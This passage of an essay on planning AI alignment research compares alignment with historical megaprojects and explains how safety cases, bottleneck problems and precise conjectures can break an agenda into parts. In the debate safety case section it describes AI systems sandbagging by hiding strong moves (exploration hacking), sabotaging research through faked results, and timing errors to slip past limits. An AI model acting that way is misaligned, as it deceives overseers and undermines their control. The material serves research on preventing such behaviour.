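| Science known? | Mostly. Physicists understood fission but knew little about plutonium. | Yes. Newton's laws gave the route, and rockets had reached orbit. | Yes. Biologists could already sequence short stretches of DNA. | Mostly. Nobody had studied a self-heating plasma on this scale. | No. Biologists did not know which genetic changes cause cancer. |
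| Success visible? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes. The target is ten times as much fusion power as heating power. | Partly. Death rates change slowly and for many reasons. |
| Parts testable? | Mostly | Yes | Yes. Each laboratory could check its own stretch. | Partly. Only the whole machine can produce the plasma. | Partly. Doctors could test one drug on one cancer. |
| Failure survivable? | Yes, during development | Mostly. A fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and NASA redesigned the capsule. | Yes | Yes, but repairs to faulty parts take years. | Yes. Research continued after failed trials. |
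| One authority? | Yes, the US Army | Yes, NASA | Partly. US agencies led an international group. | No. Seven members supply the parts. | No. Many independent teams shared the funding. |

Five projects can't show which of these conditions causes success, especially when people already know how most of them turned out. The table is more useful for ruling out simple lessons. ITER is decades late despite having a very clear measure of success. The Human Genome Project finished early, even though no single authority fully controlled it. The war on cancer fell far short of a cure, but cancer deaths fell substantially during it, partly because fewer people smoked.

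For the goal of aligning systems smarter than people, most of the answers are no. Researchers have no agreed theory of how a network comes to have goals, and a system that looks aligned may behave well only during tests. They can test a lie detector by itself, but not yet on the systems that matter most. Several competing companies control the work. People disagree about whether humanity would survive a failure. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that the risk of extinction rules out trial and error, so researchers must solve alignment before anyone trains "transformatively smart" agents. Someone who expects dangerous systems to fail in small ways first would disagree.

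The war on cancer is therefore the closest match of the five projects. For a narrow goal, such as proving that one firewall drops every malformed packet, the answer to all five questions is yes, and researchers can plan the work much like an ordinary engineering project.

Martin and Halina reach a similar conclusion about AI in general and also point to the Manhattan Project's historical circumstances. Many of the world's best physicists had come to the United States as refugees from Europe, and fear of a German bomb kept them working towards one goal. Martin and Halina also thought that no AI project came close to the Manhattan Project's cost, about $30 billion in recent money. AI companies now spend far more than that each year, so this difference no longer applies to AI development, though it still applies to safety organisations such as MIRI, whose budgets are tiny by comparison.

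### The failure of the plutonium gun

Martin and Halina also write that the Manhattan Project needed very little new nuclear physics. But according to *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter in the official history of Los Alamos, experiments had not fully confirmed that a bomb was feasible when the laboratory opened in April 1943 to design one. That July, the laboratory completed its first physics experiment, using an almost invisible speck of plutonium. The speck released enough neutrons per fission to justify the plutonium factory that the government had already decided to build at Hanford.

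The laboratory planned to use a gun for both its fuels, uranium and plutonium. The gun would fire one piece of fuel into another to form a mass large enough for a chain reaction. If stray neutrons started the reaction too early, the pieces would melt before they came together. A plutonium gun therefore had to be unusually fast, and its fuel had to be unusually pure.

The laboratory kept another method, implosion, in reserve. Explosives around a sphere of fuel squeeze it inwards, which takes much less time than firing a gun. Seth Neddermeyer ran the early experiments "in relative obscurity", according to an online history by the US Department of Energy, and struggled to make the sphere collapse evenly. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a much faster implosion would solve several problems at once. On 28 October the laboratory's governing board decided to push ahead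 with the work, and by the end of the year implosion had the same priority as the gun.

The bad news about the gun came partly from an unsuccessful project to build a bomb from uranium hydride. Physicists measured how uranium absorbs neutrons for this project. The bomb turned out to be inefficient, but the measurements implied that plutonium in a reactor would sometimes absorb an extra neutron and become plutonium-240, an isotope the physicists feared would emit neutrons spontaneously.

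The plutonium they had studied so far came from a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and had absorbed few neutrons. In the summer of 1944 they received the first samples from a reactor at Oak Ridge and found plutonium-240 in them, which confirmed the fear. Plutonium from Hanford would give off so many neutrons that no practical gun could be fast enough. Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another enormous factory, which nobody could build in time.

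On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. The laboratory's history calls implosion the only real hope, "and from current evidence a not very good one". The director, Robert Oppenheimer, moved implosion from the division that had focused on guns to two new divisions. Robert Bacher's division experimented with implosion and designed the bomb, and George Kistiakowsky's developed the explosives. Hans Bethe continued to run the theoretical work, and Deke Parsons, who had led the gun work, now concentrated on building and delivering the complete weapon. According to *Final Bomb Design*, the laboratory also brought in soldiers, an experienced industrial engineer and a rocket research team from the California Institute of Technology.

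On 7 August 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave the army a revised timetable. He promised a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and, if the experiments went well, implosion bombs in the second quarter of that year. The laboratory tested its implosion device on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after the plutonium gun failed.

The Manhattan Project never tested a complete uranium bomb because one bomb needed all the purified uranium available. Engineers tested every component instead, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023), and they trusted the bomb's simple design enough to use it. They had less confidence in the implosion design, so they tested the whole device.

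The laboratory recovered quickly because it had people working seriously on implosion almost nine months before it needed them. It could also tell from a measurement that the gun would fail. The cyclotron samples had not revealed this problem, which is a reason to test an AI safety method on models like those that developers will actually release. But unlike plutonium, some AI systems can already recognise tests and could change their behaviour in response.

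### Reference-class forecasting

The Manhattan Project's planners estimated that it would cost about $148 million from 1942 to 1944. By 1946, the government had spent $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. Planners who study only the details of their own project tend to underestimate costs because they imagine each step going well. Reference-class forecasting, which Bent Flyvbjerg developed from the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, instead bases estimates on what happened in similar projects.

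Suppose engineers estimate that a tunnel will cost $100 million. A forecaster would check their estimate in three steps:

1. Choose a reference class. She finds ten completed tunnels of a similar kind, without picking only the successful ones.
2. Work out the distribution. She divides each tunnel's final cost by its original estimate and gets 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.5.
3. Place the new project in the distribution. The middle of the range is 1.35, so her central forecast is $135 million. Eight of the ten tunnels cost no more than 1.9 times their estimate, so a budget of $190 million should be enough about 80% of the time.

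She should then adjust the forecast only if she has evidence that this tunnel differs from the other ten. A planner's confidence doesn't count as evidence, since the planners of the other tunnels were probably confident too.

Flyvbjerg has collected a database of more than 16,000 projects. *Why do big projects go wrong* (The Economist, 2023) reports that only 8.5% of them met their initial estimates of cost and time, and only 0.5%, or about one in 17 of those, also delivered the promised benefits. In *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget*, Flyvbjerg treats the missing benefits as the more serious failure, since they are the reason for building anything.

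Cato Institute's *Megaprojects* gives Flyvbjerg's estimate that nine in ten of the largest projects exceed their budgets. The Channel Tunnel cost 80% more than planned, Boston's "Big Dig" road tunnels 220% more, and the Sydney Opera House 1,400% more. The Opera House's final cost was therefore 15 times the estimate, about the same ratio as for the Manhattan Project.

Two of Flyvbjerg's explanations apply well to research. According to PMI's *What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why*, managers suffer from "uniqueness bias", the belief that their project is too unusual to learn from others. They also commit to one concept before anyone has properly analysed the alternatives. An agenda's founder could easily make both mistakes. Knowing about them doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Flyvbjerg's own team helped assess the risks of HS2, a British high-speed railway whose estimated cost had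 doubled by 2023.

This data still doesn't justify giving a grand research agenda a 0.5% chance of success. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects* (2021) describes a sample of 2,062 projects that Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester used to compare costs and benefits. The sample covers 104 countries but only eight types of project: bridges, buildings, bus rapid transit, dams, power plants, rail, roads and tunnels. Engineers know that a bridge is possible before they start, and they can usually finish it if the funding continues. The goal of a research agenda, however, may be impossible to reach, and cost overruns don't measure that kind of failure.

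Most agendas also lack the forecasts that the method needs. A railway has a budget, an opening date and a predicted number of passengers, but agent foundations had no published date or total cost for its end state, so nobody can calculate an overrun. The method also measures how far projects miss their forecasts, which is different from how valuable they are. The Manhattan Project would fail on cost although it produced the intended weapon, and basic research sometimes pays off in ways that nobody predicted.

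The answer then depends on the choice of reference class. Among the projects in the tables, the Human Genome Project cost about 0.9 times its estimate, ITER has cost at least four times its early estimate, and the Manhattan Project cost about 15 times its estimate. If alignment belongs with unsolved problems in mathematics or with the war on cancer, there may be no sensible estimate to multiply.

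The method is much more useful for a single project within an agenda. A team that expects to build a new test for deception in three months can look at how long its last ten tests took. If most took twice as long as expected, six months is the better forecast. The team can make this forecast without deciding which past projects alignment as a whole resembles.

### The "Manhattan Project framing"

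Some philosophers think the comparison distorts people's view of the goal as well as their plans. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (Mind & Language, 2026), Friederich and Dung examine the common suggestion that people should "solve the alignment problem" so that AI systems never take control of human affairs. They find that people often treat alignment as binary, a natural kind, a mainly technical and scientific problem, realistically achievable, or something they can clearly define in measurable terms. They argue that each assumption may be false and that the framing may encourage people to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible.

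The binary assumption is that a system is either aligned or not. Current systems vary by degree. For example, one model may deceive its users in 5% of tests and another in 1%. But alignment can still have a pass mark, just as bridges vary in strength but each one either carries a given lorry or collapses. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky sets a very low pass mark, asking only for a significant chance that anyone survives. Having a pass mark makes a binary goal defensible for a particular system in a particular use, but the goal becomes misleading when people apply the result to the system's next version.

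Gold is a natural kind because every piece of it shares an atomic structure, whatever people call it. Jha and colleagues distinguish three competing concepts of alignment, which makes it doubtful that all aligned systems share one thing that researchers could discover. But engineers don't need a natural kind. Regulators wrote the standard for "airworthy", and manufacturers build planes that meet it. The objection that alignment isn't a natural kind is therefore weak against a team that writes its own definition, and much stronger against one that expects a single discovery to satisfy everyone's definition.

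The problem may not be mainly technical. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that values strongly influence even experimental alignment research and that researchers manage this influence badly. For example, researchers who train a model on people's ratings have to choose whose ratings to use and what to do when raters disagree. Dung calls for researchers to be open about their values and to accept criticism from outside the field, including from the public.

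*Why Solving Alignment Is Likely a Category Mistake* makes a related complaint, that "AI that does what we want" leaves open who "we" are. One commenter replied that alignment in the technical sense does not usually include this question, but thought that sense arguably useless. Separating how to aim a system from who chooses its goal does make sense, since an engineer can build a car's steering without choosing the destination. If Soares is right that nobody can aim a highly capable system at any goal, such systems still lack the steering. The two questions are harder to separate in experiments where ratings supply both the means of aiming the system and the goal.

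The Manhattan Project also shows the limits of purely technical success. Martin and Halina recall the Franck Report, in which nuclear physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in war and foresaw an arms race. The government used the bomb anyway. Scientists who solved a technical version of alignment might have as little control over what companies or governments did with it.

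Whether alignment is achievable depends partly on how people define it, and the impossibility theorems rule out only some versions. *Why Solving Alignment Is Likely a Category Mistake* raises a different doubt by comparing alignment to a good marriage or to stability between countries, which people maintain but never finish. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also concludes that AI safety is an ongoing challenge. But ongoing work can include one-time discoveries that make the rest far easier, as vaccines did for doctors, who will always have to fight infections.

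Yudkowsky argues that the problem isn't impossible in principle. He thinks that if people received a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Even if he is right about how simple the answer would look afterwards, a team without the textbook might need the hundred years, and a realistic plan has to fit the time available.

The assumption that researchers can operationalise alignment has the least support. After the test explosion in July 1945, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded. Researchers have useful measures for parts of alignment, such as whether a tool finds a goal that another team planted in a model, but none that would identify an aligned superhuman system. Measures often improve along with the science, but this means that part of the project is working out what success looks like, which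 the Manhattan Project did not have to do.

Friederich and Dung's claim about speed is plausible, because if alignment is seen as a one-off technical problem, a company that announces a solution can treat the announcement as permission to go ahead. The race metaphor can also mislead people about their rivals. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but Germany was nowhere near having one by the end of the war.

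However, the same framing can support delay. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* treats alignment as a problem that researchers must solve before training certain systems, which is an argument for postponing that training until they solve it. How the framing affects decisions probably depends on whether people think the solution is close.

The framing is easiest to defend in a narrower form. Before anyone deploys a system that could take control, its developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators would then approve or reject it. They could do this without assuming that alignment is a natural kind or that one approval is permanent. They would still need a measure that a capable system couldn't game, and nobody has one yet.

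### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky has also compared alignment to spaceflight. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published, he imagines a world where people want to fly to the Moon but have never heard of Newton's laws. Beth works at an institute that studies the mathematics of rocket flight. When Alfonso asks why she isn't designing rockets, she replies that people who can't explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun won't be able to aim a rocket at the Moon and land it softly.

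Beth is working on the "tiling positions" problem, which is how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth and returning to its starting point. Nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannonball, but she hopes solving the problem will make people less confused about how things move in space.

With Newton's laws, the solution takes one line. For a circular path just above the ground, ignoring air and mountains, gravity must supply exactly the acceleration that bends the cannonball's path around the Earth:

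v² ÷ R = g

Here v is the cannonball's speed, R is the Earth's radius (about 6.37 million metres) and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second per second). So v = √(gR), or about 7.9 kilometres per second. The same theory gives the speed needed to escape the Earth, which is √2 times as great, or about 11.2 kilometres per second. Solving the toy problem therefore provides information about rockets. MIRI hoped its simplified problems about agents would be similarly useful for understanding AI.

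The analogy explains well why someone might study a problem that nobody has in practice. But it doesn't show that any of MIRI's problems resemble the cannonball, and readers can judge the cannonball a good choice only because they already know Newton's laws. Real rocket science also depended heavily on observation. Newton used Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which Kepler derived from decades of measurements by Tycho Brahe. Later engineers relied on trial and error to find many of the stable fuels and heat-resistant materials they needed.

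People argued about trial and error again in 2023, after a SpaceX rocket blew up before reaching orbit. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, Zvi (2023) reported property damage but, as far as he knew, no injuries, and expected the company to try again after repairing the launch pad. If Yudkowsky is right, a failed attempt to align a superintelligence would kill everyone, so nobody could try again.

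A commenter on *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* thought this missed the real disagreement. If getting a rocket right the first time costs 10% more than learning from crashes, the commenter argued, Yudkowsky must think the equivalent increase for AGI is something like 1,000%. On this reading, his main claim is that alignment is extraordinarily hard, even with plenty of safe experiments beforehand, and someone who rejects that claim has no reason to accept the analogy. The objection seems right, because the difficulty of aiming a rocket is no evidence about the difficulty of aligning an AI system. The claim needs support from facts about AI.

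In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope rejects Yudkowsky's comparisons of AI alignment with rocket science and with computer security, where defenders face intelligent attackers. A model may meet hostile users after release, but Pope thinks training it is more like raising a child than defending a computer, because the model doesn't try to defeat its own training to the extent that an attacker tries to defeat a computer's defenses. Neural networks are also less fragile than rockets, since an engineer can often delete many of a network's weights with little effect on its performance, whereas one faulty seal can destroy a spacecraft. That robustness concerns ordinary performance, though, and a network could keep its skills while its goals changed.

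The rocket analogy conflicts with the idea of a crash programme for alignment. Newton published his laws in 1687, 282 years before the first Moon landing, and an Apollo programme in 1650 would have wasted almost all its money. If alignment researchers are in Beth's position, they need time and a few good theorists much more than they need thousands of engineers.

### Lessons that transfer

Developing designs in parallel is a practice worth copying when the designs would fail for different reasons. If two independent methods each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If one flaw would defeat both, the chance may stay close to 30%. The plutonium gun failed because it was too slow, while implosion was hard to make symmetric, so each was a backup for the other. Two AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning could fail together if the reasoning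 is misleading. A better pair might combine training that aims to give a model good goals with AI control, which assumes the training has failed.

The backup also needs a team before the main method fails. Implosion would have been much less useful in July 1944 if Neddermeyer's small group had still been working on it alone. A small field can't staff a backup for every subproblem, so it should keep backups mainly for the ones many plans depend on.

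AI safety teams can also borrow the practice of early integration testing, because parts that work separately may fail together or under real conditions. Los Alamos discovered its plutonium problem when it received material from a reactor. In its HACMS programme, DARPA, the US defence research agency, had hackers attack a drone running partly verified software. An AI team can try its method on a complete, current system before perfecting it on a small one.

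A single successful test can make a theory look better than it is. In 1944 the physicists at Los Alamos predicted almost perfectly how much fuel a small experimental reactor called the Water Boiler would need. They admitted that the exact match was luck because some of their assumptions were blind. An AI team that gets a surprisingly good result should repeat the test under different conditions before relying on its explanation of that result.

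Clear measures carry over from engineering projects to AI safety research when they can change a decision. The neutron count mattered because researchers could compare it with the speed of the gun, and that comparison ended the project. A team working on a deception detector could decide in advance how many planted lies the detector must catch on a stronger model, and base a stopping rule on that number.

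The Manhattan Project's budget and schedule don't carry over to AI safety, because they depended on half a century of earlier physics, and its central control may not either. A single authority can reassign people quickly, as Oppenheimer did, but it can also commit a whole field to the wrong concept, and alignment researchers don't yet agree on the right one. They also can't count on a full-scale test like the one that showed implosion worked, if the first full-scale failure might leave no chance to try again.

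These limits apply to some parts of an agenda much more than to others. Building a shared set of tests may resemble the Human Genome Project, with many laboratories checking separate pieces, even if the whole agenda resembles the war on cancer. An assessor should therefore ask the five questions about each part before choosing a project to imitate.

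## Breaking an agenda into parts

Each part of an agenda should be a subproblem that one team can work on, with results that other people can judge before the other parts are finished. Researchers find subproblems by writing out the argument that a system is safe, by looking for an obstacle that blocks many plans, or by turning a vague question into a mathematical conjecture. Each method has guided a real agenda, but each can also produce subproblems whose solutions together would not achieve the agenda's goal.

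### By the claims of an argument

A safety case can guide research long before anyone could complete one. The writer starts from the conclusion a developer would have to defend and works out which claims would support it. She then divides those claims until each one either has evidence to support it or lacks evidence that it needs, and she treats each piece of missing evidence as a research problem.

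*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, breaks the debate agenda into parts. In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. A judge who couldn't check an answer alone may be able to do so once a capable opponent has pointed out the answer's flaws.

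The judge has to assess only a small part of the argument. Suppose one system claims that an experiment proves a new training method works, and supports this with three subclaims: the comparison was fair, the code was correct, and the result wasn't luck. The opponent attacks the weakest subclaim, and the debate moves to that one. If every claim rests on three others and the debate goes ten levels down, the full argument has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, endpoints, but the judge rules on only one. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about who is better, even though it is only one of a vast number of possible games.

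Their scenario is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system to do AI research. The system works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends out a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results. To argue that the system is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

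1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible, so neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training while the system is in use keeps its error rate below a set limit, ε.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

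To support the claim about training, the company would need to show that such good debaters can exist on real computers, that training has settled, and that it has settled on the best strategies instead of merely adequate ones. Training could settle too early if a system never tries certain strategies, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might hide a strong counterargument by never using it. Training can't reward a move the system never makes, and the scores would level off just as if the system had learned everything it could. The company therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody currently knows how to get one.

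A newcomer could start by studying one suggested test for whether a debater is holding back, which is to freeze that debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. The newcomer could deliberately build small models that hold back and see whether the test catches them. If it missed most of them, nobody should rely on it for a larger model.

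Other claims lead to problems for other specialists. The claim about wrong answers fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side could find with any feasible amount of computing. The institute's researchers hoped to prevent this with a new form of debate, in which one system breaks its answer into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. But the method gives useful answers only if small changes in those probabilities don't change the outcome, and the researchers left the evidence for that blank. The same claim needs judges who make no large systematic errors. Random errors should cancel out over many debates, but the system would learn to exploit a bias that judges share. In experiments so far, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but that result hasn't carried over to debates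 where the debaters had little or no extra information.

The claim about outcomes is partly arithmetic. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, averages one error per run, and would need ten bad actions to sabotage a paper. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But a system trying to do harm wouldn't spread its errors evenly. It could make none in 99 runs and 100 in the next without changing its average error rate. The sketch therefore relies on frequent retraining to keep the limit in force within each run, and on the resets to stop runs from coordinating.

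This sketch became the basis of the alignment section of the institute's research agenda. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, initially £15 million, that pays outside researchers to work on alignment. It invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, which match the gaps in the sketch fairly well. Complexity theorists can study obfuscated arguments, game theorists can study whether training reaches the best strategies, and cognitive scientists can study judges' errors. The best reason to break an agenda into parts this way is that these researchers don't need to agree about the whole agenda, because the sketch shows which claim their result would support.

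The method's weakness is that an argument may look complete but cover the wrong situation. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument isn't strong with current techniques and works only in settings where a few mistakes do little damage. The most dangerous systems probably won't be used in those settings.

Specialists in safety assurance, the discipline of showing that aircraft or nuclear plants are acceptably safe, object more broadly that AI researchers borrowed the name "safety case" and left out much of the method (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). British nuclear engineers formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft's safety comes from careful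 engineering decisions throughout its development rather than from passing its test flights.

Assurance engineers also start by listing hazards. They remove each hazard if they can, reduce its likelihood or severity if they can't, and record what risk remains and who accepted it. One influential AI framework considers only catastrophes involving thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask when a badly specified goal would count as a hazard under such a definition. They also object to dividing a safety case into components, such as the "pretraining safety case" proposed by Benjamin Hilton and others. Decisions at different stages of development affect one another, so a separate case for each stage could miss their combined effects.

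Most of this criticism concerns earlier AI safety cases. It applies only partly to the debate sketch, which draws its main evidence from the system's training and also covers its deployment. But Buhl and colleagues start from a pretrained model and don't consider what its developers could have done earlier, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Feakins and colleagues' example is broader, covering development, release and monitoring for two hazards, weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment. However, it relies on existing techniques, so it reveals less about which problems remain unsolved. A research funder can reasonably start from the debate sketch, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a real system would need a broader safety case like theirs.

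### By bottleneck

Most of the claims in a safety case matter only if the plan it supports remains viable. A bottleneck is a subproblem on which many plans depend, so work on it can stay useful when one plan fails. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, says he chooses problems by looking for bottlenecks, and he considers natural abstraction the most robust one he knows of. Reading an AI system's goals requires knowing what its internal concepts refer to, and setting those goals requires pointing at one of those concepts.

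In Wentworth's gas example, collisions quickly wipe out information because each one multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of the molecules' speeds. If each collision made the error ten times larger, an error in the twentieth decimal place would reach the first after about twenty collisions, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. Collisions don't change the total energy, so it remains useful for prediction. Wentworth generalises this to the claim that information that travels far through a system, or lasts a long time in it, must be approximately conserved. He calls this the Telephone Theorem.

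Natural latents extend the idea to systems with many parts. A summary Λ of two parts, X₁ and X₂, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. An observer can work out Λ from either part alone, and once she knows Λ, neither part reveals anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

If someone flips a bent coin in two batches of 10,000, either batch reveals the coin's bias to within about a percentage point. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one batch by looking at the other. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

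Suppose these conditions hold and an alien describes the coin with its own number S, which it can also work out from either batch. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so they can't both determine S unless the bias already fixes it. Anyone who knows the bias can therefore work out S. With real data this holds only approximately, but it gives people some reason to expect that a system trained on the same world will have concepts they can translate.

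Wentworth calls his two approaches "territory-first", which studies physical systems, and "mind-first", which compares trained networks. In the territory-first approach, natural latents may identify which quantities belong in a high-level description, such as the voltage and current in a circuit, but they don't give the law relating those quantities. He also wants to know why almost every technical diagram consists of boxes joined by lines, and whether a good high-level description always takes that form.

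On the mind-first line, Wentworth hopes to find a general rule for how patterns in the data end up inside a network. Researchers could use the rule to discover abstractions they hadn't thought of. He says this line is much less developed, though progress on either line would make the other easier.

The gas and the coin are unusually favourable cases, and several people who replied to Wentworth thought he was building a general theory on too few examples. One answered his question about diagrams with a counterexample. Methanol freezes at −98°C, and a simulation can reproduce that number, but nobody can draw a readable diagram that explains why it isn't −96°C, because too many interactions matter. Perhaps boxes and lines are common because people can follow only a few causes at a time, and textbooks leave out whatever doesn't fit. In that case, we can learn more from the diagrams about human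 minds than about the world. Another reader thought that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind. A third compared looking for a single formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas.

The mind-first line has a similar difficulty. According to one reply, a network that had to get 1,000 pieces exactly right before any of them helped would need on the order of e¹⁰⁰⁰ᶜ training steps, where c is some constant. If it could learn the same solution in useful chunks of at most 50 pieces, it would need only on the order of e⁵⁰ᶜ. The commenter hadn't worked this out properly or tested it. But if it is roughly right, networks may resemble one another partly because they learn in the same piecemeal way, not only because they learn about the same world.

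Wentworth mainly checks his mathematics by seeing how well it fits ordinary physical systems. The test would be stricter if someone else chose the cases. They could pick twenty everyday concepts at random, define in advance what counts as a good fit, and count how many are natural latents. Three out of twenty would suggest that the theory describes little beyond gases and coins.

A bottleneck agenda can also fail because the problem it targets isn't a bottleneck. The debate safety case doesn't use a theory of abstraction. But Wentworth claims only that "not-otherwise-doomed" plans get stuck on natural abstraction, so debate is a counterexample only if it could work, which he doubts. Anyone more hopeful about debate should be less convinced that natural abstraction is a bottleneck, whatever they think of the mathematics.

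### By precise conjecture

ARC began by asking how people can find out what knowledge a model contains, a question as broad as Wentworth's. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the standard example. A bank trains a model to predict its security camera's footage. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict a normal picture even though, at some level, it represents the fact that the picture is false. The bank wants the model to report the burglar. The visitor thought the problem made sense philosophically but had trouble translating it into experiments on current systems.

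One way to narrow the problem is to ask why the model produced its answer. Normally the picture looks fine because nobody is in the vault, but after the tampering it looks fine because the burglar altered the camera. A tool that could explain the model's answers might detect that the explanation had changed even though the answer hadn't. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The approach still needed a standard for when an explanation was good enough.

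ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes one. An explanation of a network should let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as someone could by running it on random inputs. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. Take a network M that receives a context c and a random input x. Someone who averages N random inputs has an expected squared error of Var(M) ÷ N, where Var(M) measures how much the output varies from one input to another. The principle says that for every network design there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the network's weights there is an explanation, roughly no longer than the list of weights, which together satisfy three conditions:

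- G uses about as much computation as running the network N times, or less.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no greater than the sampler's: E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))] ÷ N.
- G is "mechanistic", meaning that it reasons from the network's structure and never assumes that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has.

In an earlier version, the explanation could simply state the answer. The huge number of contexts prevents this, because a short explanation can't list an answer for each one and has to describe something that helps with all of them.

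Knowing a system's structure can reduce the need for samples. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a naive analysis predicts 50%. A sampler would need about 10,000 runs to notice the difference. If an explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. The reduction is much greater for rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. A sampler would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure that directly, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately with about three million runs in all.

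The principle covers too many systems to settle at once, but researchers can state it for one type of network and then prove or refute that statement. In 2025 ARC reported mechanistic methods that matched sampling on several mathematical problems, such as finding the chance that a random direction lies on the correct side of each of many random planes. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* later described general methods for this whole family of problems.

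ARC's 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (a plain layered network) with random weights, without running the network. The method starts from statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes them. ARC reports that for wide networks the method is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice.

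Outsiders can work on such problems without accepting the rest of ARC's agenda. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites anyone to improve on ARC's methods for random networks and offers at least $100,000 in total prizes. Michael Winer of ARC wrote in June 2026 that the work divides up very easily because each academic can take the type of function they know best.

ARC got these precise results by studying a problem further from its original question. A random network has learned nothing, so the results didn't require an explanation of its structure, and finding such explanations is the hard part of the plan. For trained networks, ARC had only partial results, on a two-layer design in which training changes just the second layer. ARC had tried harder cases first. Jacob Hilton's team there estimated the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models. Methods that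 looked inside the models did better than naive sampling but worse than sophisticated methods that didn't look inside, and the team then moved to simpler networks.

"Mechanistic" also has no formal definition, so supporters could dispute whether a counterexample to the general principle counts. The next step is to detect structure in a trained network and turn it into a useful explanation. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and he says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

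Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it outputs for each input. If a trained network contained a plan scrambled this thoroughly, nobody could find the explanation in its finished weights. ARC therefore hopes to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the more ordinary problem that much of what a language model learns is brute fact. For example, "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", and no deeper mathematics explains why. One hope in the paper is that a search for explanations will learn to accept such facts wherever ordinary training does.

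Even so, ARC now has claims that can be shown false, which it lacked when it was asking what a model knows. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the agenda as two bets. The director thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but puts the chance that people can find such explanations for neural networks with reasonable effort at "still less than 50-50". The director also makes forecasts more specific than those of most long-horizon agendas, giving ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time and, if the agenda is going to fail, a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

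### The arithmetic of required parts

A plan that works only if all its parts succeed is less likely to succeed than any single part. If ten parts each have an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% each, it is about 11%. For the plan to have an even chance, each part would need about a 93% chance.

However, parts of the same agenda are rarely independent. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case each part has a 95% chance of success, or hard, in which case each has 65%. The average is still 80%, but the chance that all ten succeed is (0.95¹⁰ + 0.65¹⁰) ÷ 2, or 31%. Early successes are also evidence that alignment is easy, so after five of them the team should raise its estimate for the sixth part from 80% to 91%.

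Alternative methods also raise the overall chance of success, by an amount that depends on where a team adds them. The table compares several plans whose ten parts each have an 80% chance of working.

| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The ten parts are independent | 11% |
| The parts share the same easy or hard world | 31% |
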